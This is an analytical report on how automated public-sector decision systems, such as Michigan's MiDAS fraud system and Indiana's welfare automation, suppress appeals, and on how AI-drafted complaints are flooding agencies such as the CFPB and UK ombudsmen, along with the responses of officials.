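Many people dropped out at the first step of Michigan's unemployment fraud checks. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched claimants' records for signs of fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), a lawsuit brought by five claimants. MiDAS used fixed rules and no machine learning. When an employer's wage records didn't match what a claimant had reported, it sent her a questionnaire. She had 14 days to reply on paper, or 10 if she had opted for electronic messages. If she missed the deadline, the agency's rules treated her silence as proof of deliberate fraud.

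Replying did not always help. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if she also indicated that she had not meant to mislead anyone, and the program could not judge intent. The agency then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. In them, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid her, but not why it thought she had lied. She owed the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and had 30 days to appeal to a judge. If she didn't appeal or pay, the state could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

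The system relied on people reading messages they had no reason to expect. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account the following May, and a year after that the agency found she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming anything. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and the agency wrote to her old address. It took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages, and she said she learned of the fraud findings only when she tried to claim again in 2017. Mendyk conceded that she had mistakenly reported the wrong wages and that she was responsible for keeping her address current. Neither woman was blameless, but an agency that wants to find its errors has to hear from people like them too.

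Michigan is unusually informative because the state later checked the cases that nobody had appealed, which is rare. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports on every such case from October 2013 to August 2015. The numbers of reversals below are calculated from its percentages.

| Fraud findings without an appeal | Cases | Share reversed | Reversed (approx.) |
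|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Flagged by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Claimants had taken only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period through the appeals process, about 7% of the total. Even if every one of those appeals had exposed a wrong finding, they would have caught only about one wrong finding in ten.

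"Wrong" covers two kinds of case here. In most of the reversals, the claimant had been overpaid but had not tried to cheat, so the debt was real but the penalty was unjustified. In others, the overpayment itself was doubtful. Suppose a worker earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. An agency that has only the quarterly total and spreads it evenly will record about $460 for every week, including the weeks when she earned nothing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a batch of 6,872 reversals, 72% of which involved averaged wages. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar flaw.

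The 44% reversal rate among cases that staff had handled suggests that human review may not prevent wrongful decisions. Staff worked from the same decision rules as the program, so a claimant could still be guilty by default after an official handled her case. The rate was lower than for the program's own decisions, but that doesn't prove the officials did better, because the cases passed to them may have been stronger.

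The most quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review of some of the computer-only cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full review found a rate of 85%.

Few people appealed, but their appeals were strong evidence of error. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that, according to the state auditor, judges upheld only 8% of the misrepresentation findings they reviewed. The backlog of unemployment appeals of all kinds, which had begun to grow before MiDAS started, peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. So an agency can have a large appeals backlog even when most of the people it has wronged don't appeal.

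It is less clear that the signal reached anyone who would act on it. A later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* recorded an agency lawyer's testimony that his advice against the fraud rules "went unheeded". The director said she had been unaware of any real problems. She turned off the automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In November the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

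Court remedies came late. One lawsuit ended in a settlement under which the state suspended collections and reviewed the old findings, and the agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). That was more than eight years after the software stopped making the decisions. The class action settlement awarded $20 million to about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

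### Indiana: reasons, documents and nobody to ask

In Indiana, people usually knew they had lost their benefits but couldn't find out why or get help putting it right. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process claims for food assistance (SNAP), cash payments to poor families with children (TANF) and public health insurance for people on low incomes (Medicaid). About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Previously, a local caseworker had looked after a set of families and guided them through the forms. Under the contract, each document became a task in a computerised queue, and claimants spoke to a different operator every time they rang.

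Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, measured how Indiana's new system affected enrolment. The system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, before the state halted the rollout because the system was working so badly. Wu and Meyer compared the change in enrolment in these counties with the change in the 33 still under the old system, leaving out the two most populous counties because they resembled none of the automated ones. The comparison assumes that enrolment in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is easier to accept because their food assistance caseloads had moved almost in parallel for the previous 18 years, through recessions and expansions.

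One year after automation, enrolment in the automated counties was 15% lower for food assistance, 24% lower for cash payments and 4% lower for Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. The rate at which people joined fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, so the difference came mostly from how many people dropped out. More people dropped out of programmes that required more paperwork. Families on cash payments had to prove their eligibility every six months and report every change in income, while people on Medicaid usually renewed once a year, which gave them fewer chances to fail a renewal.

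Wrongful refusals probably account for most of the fall in enrolment, though some of the people who dropped out may have been ineligible. Wu and Meyer found that the people the system pushed off the rolls tended to have lower incomes, less education and more disabilities than those who stayed. But among new applicants, the less needy were more likely to be deterred. So the same burden can screen new applicants fairly sensibly and still remove the wrong people at renewal, and those people are probably also among the least able to appeal.

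The procedure itself explains much of the silence. Call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered, and by early 2009 the system had lost track of nearly 283,000 documents. Staff tended to treat a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented claimants, the state could ask for 20 to 30 documents and reject an application if one was missing. The rejection letter then cited failure to cooperate without naming the missing document. Some operators recommended refusals early to improve their own timeliness figures, and told applicants to reapply or appeal, either of which could take months.

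The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) that these notices were unconstitutional, saying that giving people information from which they might deduce the reason for a refusal "is no process at all". But it let the state refuse food assistance to applicants who really did not cooperate, and it declined to require a caseworker even for the disabled claimant who had brought the case, provided that the state accommodated her in some other way. The state therefore had to give reasons for refusals, but did not have to bring back the caseworkers who used to explain them. Indiana had already cancelled the IBM contract in December 2009, more than two years before the ruling, and gone back to local offices with more face-to-face help. Four years after the cancellation, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere.

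The Indiana and Michigan cases both support the idea that automation makes people less likely to speak up, but neither isolates the effect of the software. Indiana removed caseworkers when it computerised the queue. Michigan's consultants had recommended that an examiner review the program's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire explain the accusation more clearly, but the agency chose a form that didn't warn people that failing to reply would count as fraud. Fewer people might have stayed silent under a better-designed system.

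For the same reason, neither case can show whether people are less inclined to challenge a machine than an official. They might defer to a computer because it seems impartial, or challenge it more readily because they feel no embarrassment about contradicting it. Finding out would take an experiment in which everyone gets the same refusal, reasons and way to appeal, and only the stated decision-maker differs. Even a large difference might matter little in practice if people don't know that a program is involved, as Mendyk didn't when one accused her.

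### What a person needs in order to object

Indiana's claimants lacked evidence about how the system had treated them, as well as good reasons for its decisions. Among the resolved cases in Stewart's collection, people who obtained some evidence of this kind won 101 of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. All four people who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

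These figures don't show that access to records causes success, and Stewart presents them only as a diagnosis. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove, and strong cases are more likely both to win access and to succeed. The coding adds to the problem. Stewart did it alone and, in borderline cases, counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which claimants with good cases are more likely to be able to do. The figures are still consistent with Indiana, where a claimant who couldn't tell which of 25 documents had gone missing had nothing to contest.

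Better explanations of machine-learning systems may not close this gap. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider a loan applicant who learns from an explanation tool that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. They show that the lender's model must be wrong in at least one case that resembles hers, but its decision in her own case may still be right. Because the explanation seems absurd, she might wrongly take it as proof that the model misjudged her.

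They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. The information on file may be false, and correcting it would change the result. The system may have ignored a fact about the person that would have settled the matter. Or several equally well-supported models may disagree about her, in which case the lender has no basis for preferring the one that refused her. A benefits claimant often has the first two kinds of evidence at home. The worker with $6,000 in wages could have refuted the average with six payslips if she had known that the agency had averaged her wages. But only the institution, or an outside expert with access to its data, can show that other models disagree.

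A person can also be stuck without a decision to object to. Many agencies promise that a human will look at cases the software can't easily handle, but do Nascimento, in *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, points out that these cases may be left waiting. People with irregular incomes, mixed documents or unusual addresses are the most likely to end up in this queue. Until someone gets to their file, they have no refusal to appeal, even though a payment may have stopped or a deadline may be running. The article is an opinion piece without data on such queues, but it cites an OECD finding that 35 of 36 member countries use AI somewhere in government and only eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about it.

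People who reach a human may also find that the person cannot correct the error. In Michigan, the unit that collected fraud debts took claimants' calls but had no power to stop a collection. When callers asked about an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

Cost is another barrier. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases in Stewart's collection. The claimants who did not obtain evidence in resolved cases all had fewer resources.

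### Social Security's automated phone line

The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits to tens of millions of people, who have no other provider. In 2025 it expanded the use of an automated agent on its national phone line. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reported that automation handled 1.6 million of the roughly 5.1 million calls in September 2025 (31%). Callers with complicated problems could try to get past it by saying "agent". By June 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) put the share at nearly 40%. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports that in October the agency said its average time to answer had fallen to 5.6 minutes, from 28 minutes two years before, and that no caller had heard a busy signal for six months.

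Some of this improvement is well supported. The agency's inspector general audited the figures in *SSA's Telephone Metrics*, and Moore, writing for an advocacy group for older people, summarises the results. Abandoned calls fell from 3.4 million in January 2025 to 911,000 in September, while the agency handled 65% more calls than in the previous fiscal year. A phone line that more people can get through to is also a better channel for complaints.

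The average answer time is a less reliable measure. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reported that it leaves out callers who hang up or get a busy signal. Callers who chose to hold for a member of staff in June 2025 waited 64.5 minutes on average. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a think tank that has criticised the cuts at the SSA, adds that about 1,000 staff moved from local offices to the phones from July 2025. Part of the gain therefore came from extra phone staff, and moving them may have made it harder to see someone in person.

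None of these figures shows whether the automated agent resolved the calls it handled. A call counts as handled when a man asks for his payment date and gets it, but it may also count when a woman rings because her payment was wrong, can't make the software understand, and gives up. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *Fact Checking the Frankster 2.0* cites reports that the agency marks calls as completed whether or not the caller reached a person, but the committee is an advocacy group relaying complaints. The agency could settle the question by counting how many callers ring again within a week about the same matter, and how many of the people who said "agent" reached one.

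### Denied treatment and rare appeals

American health insurance for people over 65 provides a more recent example of silence after a refusal. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover people who choose them over the traditional public programme. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted 3.2 million full or partial denials in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials appealed.

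That works out at about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 reversals. The 2.8 million denials that were not appealed were probably correct more often. But even if they were wrong only a tenth as often, about 8% of the time, they would include some 230,000 wrong denials, about three quarters of the number reversed on appeal. Some reversals will rest on further records from the doctor, and the figures don't separate denials in which software played a part from the rest. Appeals are this rare even though patients usually have a doctor who knows the rules and wants to be paid.

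In January 2026 Medicare brought prior authorisation by AI to its traditional programme, which had seldom required it, through a pilot called WISeR in six states. Technology companies screen requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, and a clinician has to confirm any refusal. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so a wrongful refusal can be profitable until somebody appeals. If people appeal these refusals as rarely as they appeal those of Medicare Advantage plans, a small number of reversals would be weak evidence that the pilot works well.

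### Fewer complaints or fewer errors

Digital services can also make people speak up. When Boston gave residents a smartphone app for reporting problems in the city, service reports rose by 33%. Street conditions had presumably not worsened that much, so most of the increase came from people who previously would not have reported a problem they saw. Some of the additional reports may have been about problems that others had already reported. New Orleans plans to have AI answer its 311 line, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI, Get Me a Human!* (2026), and reports could rise if the AI answers at once in any language, or fall if callers find it exhausting. Whether automation leads people to speak up more or less depends a great deal on which step of the process it changes. The Boston app made a reporting channel easier to find and use for people who could already see the problem, whereas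 MiDAS failed at an earlier step, with people who did not know they had a problem.

A fall in complaints can also be good news. Software applies a rule the same way every time and doesn't lose its temper or transpose two digits late on a Friday. If it removes half of the errors, appeals should drop, and an agency that reports the drop as progress will be right. The difficulty is that reversals (*R*) depend on the share of wronged people who contest a decision and win, as well as on the number of wrong decisions (*F*). If *s* is that share, then

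*R* = *F* × *s*.

When *R* falls by half, *F* or *s* may have halved, or both may have changed. An agency can't tell which from the complaint figures alone, so it needs a separate measure of *F* or *s*.

The most direct way to learn whether few complaints mean few errors is to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody contested. For an agency making 100,000 decisions a year, checking 1,000 would give the error rate to within about two percentage points, which is enough to tell 5% from 10%. Michigan carried out a more thorough review, though only after the damage was done. It showed that most of the state's original findings were wrong even though few people had contested them, so people's silence did not mean there were few errors.

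An agency can also vary how easy it is to object without changing the decisions. Suppose it sends a clearer notice to a random half of the people it refuses. For every 10,000 refusals, the old notice leads to 300 appeals, of which 150 succeed, and the new one leads to 500, of which 240 succeed. The 200 extra appeals uncover 90 more errors, so the old notice was leaving mistakes uncorrected. If only five of the extra appeals had succeeded, the old notice would mostly have been deterring appeals that were going to fail. Indiana created a similar comparison by accident when it halted its rollout partway through the state, and Wu and Meyer could learn from it only because they had enrolment records for every county.

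Most agencies' files already contain clues to wrong decisions and missed notices. Someone who loses a benefit for missing paperwork and qualifies again a month later was probably eligible all along. An appeal that arrives just after the state has taken a tax refund suggests that the original notice never arrived. Returned post is clearer evidence of a missed notice. Between December 2014 and October 2016, several of the Michigan agency's letters to Kristen Mendyk came back as undeliverable, including a demand for $30,080 and the notice that the agency had reconsidered her case.

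## What happens when citizens use AI to complain

Chatbots have made several steps in appealing a wrong decision much easier. Someone who has lost a benefit can ask one to explain the notice, name the body that hears appeals and write the letter. Chatbots don't help people like Kristen Mendyk in Michigan, who never saw the notice, and they can't supply records that only the agency holds. But they remove most of the work for people who know what was decided against them and dread the paperwork. A Computer Weekly columnist wrote that an AI-drafted appeal against a council tax band takes one click and costs about 12p. In Shavell's model, the cost of appealing deters people with hopeless cases, and 12p is too little to do that.

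Many public bodies report rising complaints, and many of them attribute the rise to AI. If automation were simply reducing citizens' voice in public services, complaints should be falling.

### Eighty-four surges

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) contains the broadest collection of such reports. It defines agentic flooding to include requests that become more complex as well as more numerous. It also counts ordinary chatbots as AI agents, so the term covers both a person who pastes a chatbot's letter into an email and software that files claims by itself.

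They searched 12 countries and the same 13 areas of government in each, from benefits and tax to courts and freedom of information. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further rounds of prompting gathered and challenged evidence on nearly all of them, and Schmitz reviewed each recommendation to keep or drop a case. Each case needed a specific way in which AI could make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a public statement by officials or a reputable outside source linking the change to AI. Only 84 cases, fewer than one in twenty, met all three conditions, and they came from 11 jurisdictions. The public statement requirement excluded the most cases.

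Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services supplied the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9). Requests had become longer or more complicated in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. In 34 cases, about two in five, requests were recorded as longer or more complicated but not more numerous, so the total of 84 overstates the evidence for growing citizen voice.

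In 87% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, a person used a chatbot to write legally sophisticated text and then submitted it by hand. Some submissions to German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most people seemed to be acting in good faith, but the cases include fake medical certificates in Brazil and organised mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States. The researchers found no sign yet of software agents using government websites unaided, but their yearly figures stop at 2025 and agents have improved quickly since.

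Schmitz and colleagues say their data support no causal or quantitative claim about AI's role. Only 25 of the 84 cases include volume figures, and in some of those, volume began rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The search collected only positive cases, so it can't show what share of services has a problem.

They argue that the collection should still be taken seriously, because explaining it away would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the mistakes need not be independent. Officials read the same news, and an agency with a backlog has reasons to blame AI rather than understaffing. The evidence that AI makes letters longer is better than the evidence that it prompts extra ones. An official can often tell that a chatbot wrote a letter, for example because it cites made-up case law, but can't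 tell whether the sender would have written without one.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards complaints to financial companies and tracks their replies, has the most detailed figures. The complaints it receives are also a good test case for users who cannot switch providers, because most concern credit bureaus, which keep files on people's borrowing that people cannot move elsewhere.

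| Year | Complaints to the CFPB |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

These totals come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). They are consistent with a reported fivefold rise since 2022, which would put the 2022 total at about 1.3 million, between the 2021 and 2023 totals. But complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of complaints in 2025. Complaints about it had grown about 37-fold in six years, while all other complaints had grown roughly fourfold.

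Two papers on AI writing help test how much of this growth AI caused. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers 687,241 complaint texts from January 2022 to August 2024. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the share with AI-written passages was 15.3% by August 2023 and then levelled off at 17.7%. Even if none of those people would have complained without AI, it would have raised the total by only about 22% (1/(1 − 0.177) = 1.215), but the total rose by 92% between 2023 and 2024. The detection method misses text that people edited heavily, so the true share was higher, but it would have to be nearly half to explain the whole rise.

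The CFPB names several other causes. Credit repair firms use its complaint system as a business tool, influencers tell their followers to file, and some new companies dispute accurate entries to raise their clients' credit scores. AI probably makes this easier. No comparable estimate of the AI share exists for 2025, when complaints doubled again, and AI may explain more of that year's growth.

British figures are patchier. For *Generative complaints*, the journalist Martin Rosenbaum used information requests to get three years of monthly numbers from a dozen complaint bodies, including the ombudsmen for councils, housing and the health service. He found a broad rise across them and a significant increase in freedom of information requests to central government. None of the bodies seemed to have analysed AI's part in this. Rosenbaum would be surprised if AI had played no part, but he calls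 the evidence circumstantial, since people may simply have become readier to complain or have more to complain about. Lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer likewise only suspect a link between AI and the growth in information requests. The Computer Weekly columnist reports that benefit appeals to the Department for Work and Pensions are up by more than 60% since 2022, but this means little without knowing how many decisions people could have appealed.

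The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, received 14,259 new complaints in the year to March 2026, 37% more than the year before. CILEx Regulation's *Complaints on the rise* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman accepted 8,412 of them, a rise of only 16%. These figures imply that it accepted about 69% of complaints the previous year, but that acceptances then rose by only about 30 for every 100 additional complaints. Some of the complaints it didn't accept may have come before the lawyer had a chance to reply, so the figures don't show whether the extra complaints had merit. House sales accounted for 73% of the growth in accepted complaints. If AI were the main cause, growth should have been spread more evenly across areas of law.

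Schmitz and colleagues cite German social courts that saw their caseload grow by 55% in 2025 and attributed most of the rise to AI-generated claims. *When AI floods government services*, by the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports a warning from Germany's highest social court that AI-written objections and appeals could leave courts and agencies structurally overloaded. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*, describes a "wave" of AI-assisted complaints to Newport City Council in Wales.

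AI can also reduce complaints, even though it makes them easier to draft. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, summarises a survey of 2,196 adults commissioned by the Legal Ombudsman. Of the 22% who had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, 54% had used AI for help. Among those who used it to decide whether to complain, 47% said it influenced them against complaining and 32% said it influenced them towards complaining. The last two percentages are based on at most 260 people, and the survey covered private services as well as public ones.

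Whether that is good news depends on the advice. A chatbot that steers people away from hopeless cases screens out weak complaints, as Shavell wanted a fee to do, at no cost to anyone. But if it tells a wrongly refused claimant that the rules are against her, she doesn't complain, and no agency can detect that a valid complaint is missing. The ombudsman had no information about what the chatbots had advised. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports on a study by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot to discuss it or to draft complaints. The researchers have the opposite worry, that the chatbots' friendly, validating tone reinforces false beliefs.

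### What AI does to a single complaint

AI helps some people make formal complaints who couldn't before. In the Legal Ombudsman's survey, three quarters of those who used AI agreed that it helped them understand the process and feel more confident about complaining. The ombudsman also found evidence that it helped with translation and improved access for neurodivergent people. These gains matter more to error correction than their number suggests, because agencies seldom hear about errors that affect people who struggle with forms.

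So far, younger people have been more likely to use AI. Among people who made or considered a complaint, 70% of under-35s had used it, against 16% of over-55s. Use was also higher among people with more education and higher incomes. The early effect may therefore be closer to the pattern in Cook County, where richer property owners appeal more often, than to the experience of claimants in Indiana.

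AI also makes many complaints worse. The ombudsman's staff reviewed their own files and saw signs of AI in 51% of them. These signs included heavy use of bold type, legal references that nobody could substantiate, and the lack of a clear request. Such signs don't prove that a chatbot wrote a letter, so the 51% is a rough estimate. The staff found that short, focused AI-assisted complaints helped to settle cases, while long, legalistic ones hid the main point and prolonged the dispute.

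Legal errors in a complaint cause more work than excess length because somebody has to refute them. TNO describes a Dutch case in which the municipality and the court both spent a great deal of time on arguments that cited non-existent sources, probably invented by ChatGPT. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, warned in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that some requests misquote the legislation. An invented argument harms a claimant most when it displaces a true one. The Michigan worker with six payslips had a winning case that fit in one paragraph. Ten pages on due process that mentioned the payslips on page eight would have made that case harder to find.

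When objecting meant spending an afternoon writing and posting a letter, officials could also infer that the matter was worth at least that much effort to the author. The Californian legislator Christopher Cabaldon, a former mayor, complained in Planning Magazine that AI can bring the effort down to zero, and asked "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" He was talking about public meetings and correspondence, where effort is often the only clue to how much people care.

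Officials lose less information when the wrong decisions are about money. Suppose a software fault takes £500 each from 100 people and £20 each from 1,000 others. If complaining takes £50 worth of trouble, only the 100 complain, and officials may never learn about the £20 version of the fault. If it takes 12p worth, all 1,100 complain. Officials can no longer tell from the number of letters which group is suffering more, but the amounts are on file, and they have now found both versions. Effort was an imperfect measure of need anyway, because giving up an afternoon is much harder for some people than for others. But officials do lose the help that effort gave them in separating justified complaints from hopeless ones, the loss calculated in the overload example.

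### Do AI-written complaints win more often?

The best evidence comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 of them from 2015 to 2024. It estimated that using AI raised the chance of getting relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). People choose whether to use AI, so to account for this the paper used an instrumental variable, meaning something that makes a person more likely to use AI but does not otherwise affect how the company responds. It also found that people who would otherwise have done badly were more likely to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would understate the benefit.

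An earlier paper, *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2023), attributed the advantage to wording. If that is right, companies may have been rejecting justified complaints because they were badly written, in which case AI helps errors come to light. Or companies may now be accepting unjustified complaints because they are well written. Nobody checked whether the complaints were justified, so the 6.9 points could come from either or both. The advantage may also shrink as more people write with AI, if part of it comes from standing out.

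Outside the CFPB, the results are less encouraging. Schmitz and colleagues report no evidence that claimants in German social courts win more often because of AI, and the Legal Ombudsman saw "a possible relationship" between heavier use of AI and complaints being harder to resolve. The difference may be that a company can settle a complaint because settling is cheap, while a judge has to rule on the law, and invented precedents don't help with that.

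AI might narrow one gap between rich and poor complainants. Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database* describes a study of nearly two million complaints since 2014, in which the average payout for a successful complaint was $1,470. Consumers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach evidence. A chatbot can remind anyone to do these things. But chatbots often seem not to, since staff at the Legal Ombudsman noticed that the lack of a clear request was one sign of AI use in its files.

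### A flood that found errors

Genuine complaints can overload a system too. CFPB officials say that AI has helped bad actors swamp their system with duplicate and spurious complaints. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, or 8% of those they received. One credit bureau made more than 90% of these returns, so it either had an unusual problem with fraud or suspected fraud more readily than other companies did. The annual totals leave out repeat complaints by the same person about the same issue.

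Meanwhile, the three national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a credit file, up from 1.3 million the year before. According to ProPublica, more than half of the 2024 credit reporting complaints in the CFPB's public database had led to relief. In 2025, about 40% did. The success rate fell, as in the overload example, but here the number of successes rose, because companies reviewed the complaints and the CFPB mostly forwarded them by computer.

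The surge in complaints would have exposed some 800,000 more errors than the year before if each of those closures were a correction, but the bureaus have not applied the category consistently. A bureau may also delete a disputed entry because that costs less than checking it, so Agarwal and colleagues' discount for undeserved reversals could be large here. The CFPB itself concluded that it "cannot rely upon" the data to show what consumers experience. This is a serious loss for systemic correction, because the agency uses complaints to decide which companies to examine, though individual correction may have been improving at the same time.

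### How officials have responded

Governments took explicit action, mostly on a small scale, in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Apart from guidance like the ICO's, government responses fall into three groups.

| Response | Cases (of 84) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to process requests | 21 | Detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil; analysing planning comments in the UK |
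| Making it harder to submit | 14 | Blocking some internet addresses from a Japanese consultation; considering fees for information requests in Australia |
| Small changes to the service | 13 | Checking that cited case numbers exist in South Korea |

Agencies most often respond by using AI to process the incoming messages, which raises the separate question of what staff used to notice when they read them. Schmitz and colleagues would prefer larger reforms, such as structured forms linked to a digital identity, but these can take years. They expect governments in a hurry to fall back on quicker measures, such as charging a fee or blocking a channel, and they expect these measures to keep services running.

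The CFPB has already taken steps in this direction. Since 4 February 2026, it has warned people trying to file a credit reporting complaint not to do so unless they have first disputed the entry with the credit bureau. NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the change, says in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that people must also agree to burdensome statements about their eligibility, and that the notices appear on other kinds of complaint too. According to Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026), the CFPB has also introduced two-factor authentication, which requires an email address and a mobile phone number, and planned to check postal addresses.

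Consumers must go to the credit bureau first, and those who can't prove an earlier dispute may now be sent back. In 88% of credit reporting complaints, the consumer claimed to have already tried the company, but the bureaus' records show different rates. The phone requirement stops credit repair firms from opening thousands of accounts, but it also blocks people who share a phone with a family member.

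mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from a British civic technology charity, explains the wider problem. The effort of filling in forms had been rationing access to public services without anyone having to announce it. When AI removes that effort, an overwhelmed system may slow down, collapse or find new ways to ration. Budgets can depend on the old rationing too. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its spending plans on past take-up, so if AI helped everyone claim what they are entitled to, ministers might decide to cut the entitlements.

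How much a new barrier deters people from complaining depends on its form. A flat fee, Shavell's remedy for hopeless appeals, also stops claimants who have strong cases but no savings. An agency could instead charge only the people who lose. With the success rates in the earlier example (80% for wrongly refused claimants and 5% for correctly refused ones), a £100 charge would cost correctly refused claimants an average of £95 per appeal, which is more than the appeal is worth to them, and wrongly refused claimants only £20. Nobody would have to pay in advance, but a one-in-five chance of owing £100 would still frighten someone living on benefits. Many places also prohibit charging for welfare applications.

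A limit on length would burden claimants less than fees or caps on the number of requests. Neither of those deals with the most common change in the 84 cases, which was that requests became longer and more complicated. Someone with a chatbot can cut ten pages to one in seconds. A tight limit would hurt claimants with complicated cases, such as a person with three part-time jobs and a disputed address, and those who write without AI and find it hard to be brief.

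Better AI will also change which barriers still work. Software already passes many of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines, and before long it may handle every form and login that a person could. The remaining barriers would be those it can't get past for its user, mainly fees and in-person appointments. These are hardest on people who are poor, disabled or far from an office, so as AI gets past more of the other barriers, the obstacles would become more concentrated on them.

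Schmitz and colleagues did not measure what happened to the people the new barriers turned away. They cite research showing that friction deters poorer and less digitally skilled people, but it predates these surges. Wu and Meyer also found that paperwork in Indiana pushed the neediest people off the rolls. In Britain, the Pensions Ombudsman's online form was temporarily unavailable in mid-2023, and a rush of complaints followed its return, so many people had waited to complain. The number who gave up is unknown. The CFPB could learn more about the effects of its own new barriers because its complaint data include postcodes. If complaints fall much more in poor districts than in rich ones after February 2026, and the share ending in relief doesn't rise in the poor districts, the notices will have turned away people with good cases.

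## Political feedback on automated government

Appeals can't fix the calendar-month rule because tribunals have to follow it too. Unless a court strikes down such a rule, only policymakers can change it, and they rarely do so for one person.

### From a private grievance to political pressure

Most bad decisions never become a political matter. For that to happen, the people affected have to blame the government rather than themselves or bad luck, find others in the same position, and reach someone who fears losing office. A woman who thinks she misfiled her payslips does not complain. If she blames the agency but believes she is the only person affected, she may appeal, but she has no reason to organise.

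In *Lessons of Welfare*, the political scientist Joe Soss (1999) compared clients of two American programmes to study how people learn whether speaking up is worth the trouble. One programme gave cash aid to poor families, and its caseworkers had wide power over them. The other paid disability insurance under more uniform rules and dealt with clients at more of a distance. Many clients of the cash programme had concluded that complaining was pointless or might bring retaliation, while disability claimants more often expected an answer. Clients treated the one office they knew as evidence of how government works in general, and Soss concluded that these beliefs help explain who acts politically.

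People on disability insurance also differed from cash-aid parents in that they had usually worked for years and carried less stigma. But Soss also found more confidence among cash-aid parents who had taken part in Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a say in how it is run. Those parents may have been more outspoken to begin with.

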